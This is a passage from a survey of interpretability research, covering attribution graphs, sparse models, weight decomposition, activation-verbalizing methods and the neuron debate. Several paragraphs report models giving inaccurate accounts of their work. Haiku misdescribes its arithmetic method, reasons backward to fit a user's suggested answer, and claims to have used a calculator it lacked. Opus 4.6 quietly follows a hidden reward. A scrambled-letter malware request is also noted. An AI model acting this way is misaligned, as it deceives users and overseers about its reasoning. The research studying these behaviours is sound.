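Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" changed the predicted last word only when done at the line break. The features for the planned word "rabbit" also made the model more likely to write "like a" earlier in the line. In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. Researchers later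 repeated the rhyme case study with a verbalizer.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path computes the sum's approximate size and another computes its last digit. In the first, features that respond to the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the second, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

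The model can't go straight from the two numbers to a feature for their sum. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from each number, p(x) + q(y), plus a constant. Suppose a feature activates whenever two numbers add up to 5. It must have positive input for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

so its input must also be positive for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which have different sums. The same equation holds with the constant included. An intermediate feature for a particular pair of digits, like an entry in an addition table, solves the problem.

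When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. When they suppressed the features for the 9 instead, the model answered 91. Adding 6 to itself would have given a last digit of 2, so this explanation does not predict every result.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also activates outside arithmetic problems. It activated, for example, on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the year of publication, 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

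### When the model misdescribes its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for its answer of 95 contained the same parallel paths as before. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learns to do arithmetic through a separate process.

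In another case, Haiku had to multiply cos(23423), which it can't compute directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out an answer of 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made 0.8 less likely. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new one. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, it gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

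When no one suggested an answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no calculation, but a graph can leave out part of what the model computes, so this absence is weaker evidence than the backward reasoning.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in these, the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does.

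One reason is the error nodes. When a user disguised a request for malware by scrambling its letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Haiku refused the request, but the graph could not show how it had detected that the request was harmful.

The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads the model to predict "Sally" again. It does not show how the model matches the second "Aunt" with the first, a step that researchers had been able to explain in small models since 2021. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter beside 1945, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

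A July 2025 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* added explanations of attention patterns in terms of pairs of features. Gao and colleagues consider this progress, but say it doesn't usually produce simple circuits because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

A graph also covers only one prompt and the features active on it. If one feature keeps another from activating, the graph doesn't show the second. Graphs of different prompts are hard to combine because different features may play the same role in each. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them.

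The weights connecting features through the residual stream are the same on every prompt, but they are hard to read as a general circuit. With millions of features, many pairs have large weights even though the two features are never active together. Restricting the analysis to features used in addition made most connections understandable. This would be harder for a subject less clearly defined than arithmetic.

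### New models and automatic labels

Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that it would take about 210 hours on a single H100 chip for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B, with more features for the larger model. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open library, connected to the website Neuronpedia, for building graphs from existing transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added a library for cross-layer transcoders.

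Researchers then extended the method to other kinds of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, though experts still had to work out the final circuits. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) graphs only the differences between a base model and a version trained to reason.

*DifFRACT* (2026) applied attribution graphs to three image-generating models. One test measured whether changing features could correct a bias toward particular colors. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium, changing features chosen with the graph corrected the bias more often, and destroyed the pictured object less often, than changing features chosen by a simpler method, which picked those that were active together. But changing the graph's features still destroyed the object a third of the time.

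*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automated the grouping of features into supernodes, using 15 graphs that people had already annotated. The procedure doesn't use the features' locations in the model or the connections between them. It also works for graphs of raw neurons, which some researchers came to prefer in 2026.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models so that their own neurons and weights would form small circuits. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

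The researchers trained the sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the error below a fixed level when they replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely harmed its performance on the task.

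The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron activates on either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Unlike an attribution graph, this circuit includes the attention pattern and needs no error nodes.

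Researchers used a circuit for closing lists to predict how the model would behave on new inputs. The circuit has to distinguish a simple list, which ends with "]", from a nested list, which ends with "]]". One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. For example, the signal could be 1 on each opening bracket and the threshold could be 0.15.

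| Text so far | Brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] (wrong) |
| Simple list after a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found that both kinds of text did mislead the model. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may use a similar method.

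Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If the total number of weights is fixed, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted three seemingly simple circuits by hand, and each took about a day. They do not expect sparse models of this kind to match the most capable dense ones.

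They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. The effect was smaller in a second test, on whether a line should end in a colon. Both tests used the same four-layer dense model.

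Each circuit still covers only one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights across all the text a model was trained on. A language model wrote a short rule for when a weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark". For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the model's loss from 2.00 to 2.10, and keeping it only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.02, the rule recovers 80% of the weight's effect. If keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply gives 2.09, those places account for 10%. A rule passed if it scored at least 75% on the first measure, scored at most 25% on the second, and applied to no more than half of the text.

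| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Sparse training clearly helped, but most of these weights still had no reliable short rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, without explaining what the weight does.

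### Decomposing the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition looks for simpler parts within the weights of an ordinary model. Training stores what a model learns in its weights, so *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that it is natural to look for mechanisms there instead of in the activations. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the matrix

W = [2 2; 1 −1]

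where the semicolon separates the rows. Every weight is nonzero, but W is the sum of [2 2; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 −1]. The first part reads the sum of the two inputs, and the second reads their difference. On the input (1, 1), the output is (4, 0), and removing the second part changes nothing. A decomposition aims to find parts like these, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of this method. It needs a lot of memory because each part is as large as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller parts that each read along one direction and write along another, as in the example. A separate network learns to predict which parts each input needs, and training tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the parts predicted to be unnecessary.

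Random removals can miss a weakness that a deliberate search would find. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a search for the combination of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal does the most damage. If one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output by 3, so the method must count both as necessary.

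Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active parts, of which each token needed 205 on average. With only the necessary parts, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how they defined "necessary". The original model had reached losses in that range after 8 to 12% of its training. The decomposition withstood a 20-step search for damaging removals fairly well, with a KL divergence of 0.83, but the divergence reached 25.3 after 160 steps. They argue that complete resistance to such removals would not necessarily be desirable.

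When each method used its usual training objective, the decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objective, although the transcoders then did worse on objectives they had not been trained on. The decomposition also covers attention layers, where it found parts that work across several heads.

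On the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues first found a circuit of 14 parts that made the same prediction with everything else removed, but it failed the stricter test, in which they removed the other parts in the most damaging way. Searching with this test produced a much larger circuit. When they removed one attention layer's output parts from the larger circuit and ran it without the rest of the model, the probability of ">" stayed close to 1. Removing the same parts from the original model lowered the probability to 0.015, so the more lenient test had missed parts that the model depends on.

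Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They found a part that activates on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and changed the direction it writes to so that the model would predict "o", making a surprised face. The edit worked without retraining, but it also affected other text. Fine-tuning with LoRA on 947 examples gave the same result with fewer side effects. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the edit did, but text elsewhere more.

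## Translating activations into words, 2020 to 2026

A written description of a neuron or an SAE feature explains what one unit responds to across many texts. Researchers have also tried to put a whole activation into words, so that someone can read what a model represents at a single token. The simplest methods produce a ranked list of words. Others train a language model to describe the activation in sentences, which can express more but are often false.

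### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens takes a transformer's last step, comparing the residual stream with each token's vector, and applies it at an earlier layer:

logits = U · norm(h)

Here h is the residual stream after the chosen layer, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and U is the matrix of token vectors. The formula skips the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and tried it on GPT-2, where the predictions usually move toward the final one layer by layer. For example, after the text "GPT-3, an aut", earlier layers favored "oreceptor" and later layers favored the correct "oregressive".

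This works only if the middle layers store information in the form that the output layer uses, and nothing in training requires them to. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens worked poorly on several families of models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top word in more than half the layers was often the current input token. The predictions were also biased. For example, if a model's later layers add 3 to the logit of "the" on every input, skipping them always makes "the" look too unlikely.

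Their tuned lens corrects both problems with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

logits = U · norm(A h + b)

The vector b supplies what the later layers add on average, and A translates the layer's way of storing information into the final layer's. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and was less biased. On Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, a lens trained on LLaMA worked almost as well as one trained on Vicuna itself.

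### Asking questions about an activation

Both lenses return only single tokens. To get sentences, *Patchscopes* (2024) copied an activation from one run of a model into another run with a different prompt. The second prompt might be a request to describe a placeholder word, where the copied activation replaces that word's own. The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight to the output.

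An ordinary language model is not trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, fine-tunes a model, the verbalizer, to do this. Barez and colleagues explain that each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. A commercial language model writes the question and answer, along with a "control prompt" that gives the activation some known content, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer learns to produce the answer from the activation and the question.

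Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mixture of about a million examples.

| Training task | Example of a question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instructions the model received |
| Classification | "Is this sentiment positive?" | The labels of an existing dataset |
| Context prediction | Which tokens came before or after this? | The text itself |

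The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. At that position, after an early layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h, scaled to the same length:

h + |h| · v/|v|

In every task, the answer comes from something people already know about the text. An oracle could therefore succeed by reconstructing the text from the activation and using it to answer, as Li and others had warned. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models fine-tuned on information that was not in the prompt. Twenty of these models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But on one of the three types of secret they tried, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

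In another test, models learned invented biographies and then received prompts containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models correctly answered about 14% of questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", up from about 5% without training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The prompts didn't contain the answers, so the oracles read more from the activations than the text of the prompt. But most of their answers were wrong, and they gave them anyway because they hadn't been trained to express uncertainty.

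Oracles are trained on questions with known answers, which excludes the questions where they would be most useful. Nobody can label an activation with what a model inferred about a user but did not state, so an oracle can only answer questions about such inferences by generalizing from questions about tone, sentiment and nearby words. If its answer is plausible, there may be no way to tell whether it came from the activation or from the question.

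### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a verbalizer without questions or known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but represents the activation as a piece of text instead of a list of features. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

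- The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
- The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.

Training minimizes the average of |h − ĥ|². To report the result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

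FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from the mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent to predict the true activation from the explanation. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because it samples words one at a time and gradients can't pass through the sampling. For open models, the verbalizer generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

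At first, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They train the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

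The training objective does not require explanations to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. Explanations stayed readable with the warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's earlier behavior. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the information depended little on their exact wording.

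During training, the explanations also improved on five tests of whether they contained information that the activation should hold. Some gains were small, such as an increase from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results do not show that an NLA reveals anything that couldn't be learned from the text.

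They think their method has an advantage over activation oracles because it doesn't use a question, and a question can prompt a plausible guess. When they trained their own oracles on a narrow dataset, rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10%. When asked about a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names.

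### Editing an explanation

If an explanation is right about what an activation represents, changing the explanation should produce a predictable change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit that researchers had earlier used to study planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the end of the first line, the NLA's explanations mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers then took three steps:

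1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout an explanation.
2. They passed the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and subtracted the results: Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original).
3. They added this difference to the model's activation at the line break, which became h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|, where α sets the strength.

The subtraction matters because the reconstructions are imperfect. It cancels the errors they share and leaves mainly the effect of the edit. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction instead had no effect on Opus 4.6.

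With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". Some results were strange, including one that ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and the method worked only about half the time.

Since the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the steering may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. This is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used. The behavior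 was fragile, though, and did not appear when they ran the same prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

### False statements

The explanations of the couplet also referred to a line that was not in the prompt, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet." Such confabulation is common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 explanations into separate statements about the text and check each one. About 64% of the statements about broad themes were correct, compared with 28% of those that named a person, place or other entity and 24% of those about specific details. The false statements were usually related to the text's subject. For example, an explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

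The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the writing steadily got worse. On average, deleting a true statement from an explanation hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual statements were false. Repetition was a better guide, since statements that also appeared in the explanations of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for recurring themes and check what they find by other methods, as they did when auditing Claude models with NLAs.

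These checks cover only statements about the text. Explanations that describe what the model suspects or intends can't be compared with a passage, and their error rate is unknown.

Other researchers later investigated how much an NLA depends on its warm start. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, first with ordinary summaries and then with deliberately false ones. In one false summary of an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft had originated in Portuguese fishing villages. Once the NLAs were trained, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the statements in their verbalizers' explanations of 1,000 new texts, counting a statement as plausible if it was true of the text.

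| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible statements after warm start | Plausible statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started with false summaries ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the other NLA, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Training on reconstruction also made the ordinary verbalizer less accurate.

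Training did remove useless material. When every summary in the warm start ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared in fewer than 100 training steps. Explanations had a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes space. A false statement that varies with the text can still help the reconstructor.

The false summaries also usually quoted the last token correctly, which is the part of an explanation that contributes most to reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. These experiments used one fairly small model and little training data. The verbalizer for Opus 4.6 makes far fewer false statements, even though its NLA reconstructed activations less well, with an FVE of 0.61.

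### Why good reconstruction does not establish truth

Suppose a verbalizer writes "about cats" whenever a text is about dogs, and vice versa. The reconstructor trains on these explanations, so it learns to turn "about cats" into a dog activation. Its reconstructions can be perfect even though every explanation is false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

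Paraphrasing would not expose this code, because a paraphrase of "about cats" is still about cats. Steering could expose it, because if a researcher changed "about cats" to "about dogs", the reconstructor would return a cat activation and the model's output would change in the wrong direction. The experiments with "mouse" and "penalty" therefore suggest that those words had roughly their normal meanings, but they did not test the other statements in the same explanations.

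*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Between 53 and 89% of the coded statements affected its reconstructions, but only 8 to 23% affected those of a second reconstructor trained separately. True statements still affected both, so an independent reconstructor can help distinguish codes from descriptions.

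False statements can also remain in explanations because they don't affect the reconstruction. Dingeto took explanations from a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the 1,517 claims had a detectable effect. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information known to be in the activation. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general subject, so many of the details in the explanations may have been absent from the activations and invented by the verbalizer.

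Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that chosen facts stay readable by a linear probe, which can then check the verbalizer's statements. With this training, a probe on Pythia-160M separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without it. The method requires changing the model and choosing the facts in advance, so it loses much of the flexibility that makes NLAs attractive.

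In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) leave the target model unchanged. They first reconstruct the source text from the activation, then have a separate model answer questions using only the reconstructed text, which a person can inspect. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning and 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest earlier method. It is better suited to statements about the text than to conclusions the model has drawn that don't appear in the text.

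### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, returned to lists of words. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, identifies the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. They run the model on 1,000 prompts and calculate how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the final residual stream at the same position and at every later one. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, which they average over positions and prompts:

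J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

logits = U · norm(J h)

The logit lens is the same formula without J. The tuned lens also multiplies h by a matrix, but one trained to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction.

The averaging separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in a particular context. As an example, the table gives invented values for a direction that represents spiders. They show how much a small push along this direction raises the logits of two words in different contexts.

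| Context | "spider" | "8" |
|---|---|---|
| The text asks for the animal's name | 4 | 0 |
| The text asks how many legs the animal has | 0 | 3 |
| A story mentions the animal again | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

When the text is a question about legs, the push raises only "8", but the J-lens still ranks "spider" first because it uses the average push. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip to the answer on such prompts. The logit lens is often good enough in later layers but less reliable in earlier ones.

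The J-lens can also show concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list in several layers. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

### Swapping and suppressing words

The J-lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in activation space, called its J-lens vector. To swap two words, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each word's vector an activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

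They repeated this on 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap changed the answer to the one implied by the new intermediate 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then works out the number of legs. This is evidence against the possibility that the swap changed the answer directly because the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8".

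They also tested whether the same vector would work across different questions. Replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China", for example, should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 with the strength doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. It tended to fail when the original word had appeared only weakly in the lens, so the model may have represented those concepts in another way.

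Some tasks did not depend on these vectors. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and had to name a famous author who wrote in its language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the swap. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, so a word's presence there does not show that the model is using it for the task.

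In the suppression experiments, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, to measure the effect on internal reasoning. Removing vectors across the widest range of layers lowered accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a given text, but it fell sharply on translation, summarization and writing sonnets. Performance on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in its activations.

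### A small part of the activation

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding up a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance at every layer.

To test whether this small part matters more than the rest, they compared average activations, without using the lens, to build representations of intermediate concepts, and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, although it contained most of the variance. This fell to 6% when they also held the concept's J-space part at its original value, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space at later layers.

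The lens selects J-space vectors by their effect on output words, so it is unsurprising that they influence what a model says. Their role in intermediate steps that the model does not state is more informative, because it did not follow from the definition in the same way.

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that fit in a single token, such as "fake" or "spider". A concept that needs several tokens may show up only as a group of related words, or not at all. To detect such concepts, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes deriving a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and comparing those directions with the activation. The J-lens also gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It may miss information that is there, so an empty result does not show that a concept is absent.

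Other researchers have used the lens to describe directions as well as activations. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) approximates a direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors and lists the tokens that score highest and lowest along it.

The paper's title refers to a theory of the brain in which many specialized processes run separately and share a small amount of information through a common "workspace". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, found that the J-space closely parallels this workspace in its limited capacity and in the variety of computations that use its contents. But they also noted that the J-space has no dedicated units and that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. They consider the J-space an important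 step for interpretability regardless of how far the comparison with the brain holds.

One of their suggestions led to an experiment in which Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. Claude then had to either name the concept or give a different example of the same kind. Removing the concept's J-lens vector from the later layers made the model less likely to output the concept's name in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier layers hardly affected the naming task, but the model gave the concept's name about five times as often when it was supposed to give a different example. A word in the lens can therefore be one that the model is keeping out of its answer.

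## The dispute over neurons as units, 2026

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders because a model's neurons seemed too mixed to interpret one at a time. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up on neurons too early. His own earlier work had helped create the belief that neurons were too mixed. He had coauthored *Zoom In*, which presented the cat-and-car neuron, and had started the OpenAI project that found good descriptions for few of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

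If neurons are understandable as they are, researchers can study the model itself and avoid the defects of trained dictionaries.

### Earlier evidence on both sides

Some researchers had never stopped studying neurons. Tigges and colleagues, who wrote the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, cite a series of these studies, starting with Geva and others (2021). On the other side of the dispute, Shone and Dunlap cite Gurnee and others (2023) among the papers that found single neurons firing on many unrelated inputs.

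In 2025, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It found that neuron-based explanations were less complete and harder to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012, so this result may not extend to newer designs.

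*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons in language models are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Using gradients to trace circuits through the neurons, it found that about 100 neurons were enough for a standard test of subject-verb agreement (for example, choosing "are" over "is" after "the keys"). This removes one argument for SAEs, that circuits of raw neurons would be too large to study, but it doesn't show that people can understand the neurons in those circuits.

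### The cat, the car and the dogs

Cammarata now thinks that the best-known mixed neurons in InceptionV1 have more ordinary explanations than superposition. If superposition explained them, a network with too few neurons would combine whatever features rarely interfere with each other, and knowing one thing that a neuron responds to would reveal almost nothing about the others.

One disputed neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata believes that it detects a V shape common to both, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article summarized by *Media Monitor* (2026). Olah and colleagues had considered a shared property unlikely, and a V shape does not obviously explain why cat legs also excited the neuron. Researchers could test the new explanation with drawings of plain V shapes, much as Olah and colleagues tested curve detectors with artificial curves.

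The other example is the circuit in which a car feature spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata and Olah, who found it in 2019, thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. To recover it, a later neuron would have to read the particular combination of dog neurons that cars activate, and Cammarata now reports that none does. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no second published case.

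Two reinterpreted examples would be little evidence about neurons in general, but Cammarata also retrained the network. He blames the original network's illegible last layer on design problems that overloaded the later layers, and on weak interpretability tools that made the layer look worse than it was. The retrained network had the same size and training data, but used design changes that engineers have since made to help deep layers learn. In its last layer, 99 to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

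Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. He found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars of every kind, while larger networks had separate neurons for many specific cars. If a lack of room forced unrelated features together, the smaller networks should instead have had more arbitrary mixtures.

This is better evidence than the two examples, because the two explanations predict different results. It shows that a network of InceptionV1's size can have a legible last layer. But someone has to judge whether a neuron represents one broad concept or several narrow ones, and with enough effort people can often think of a broad concept that covers the narrow ones.

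### How a neuron acquires new meanings

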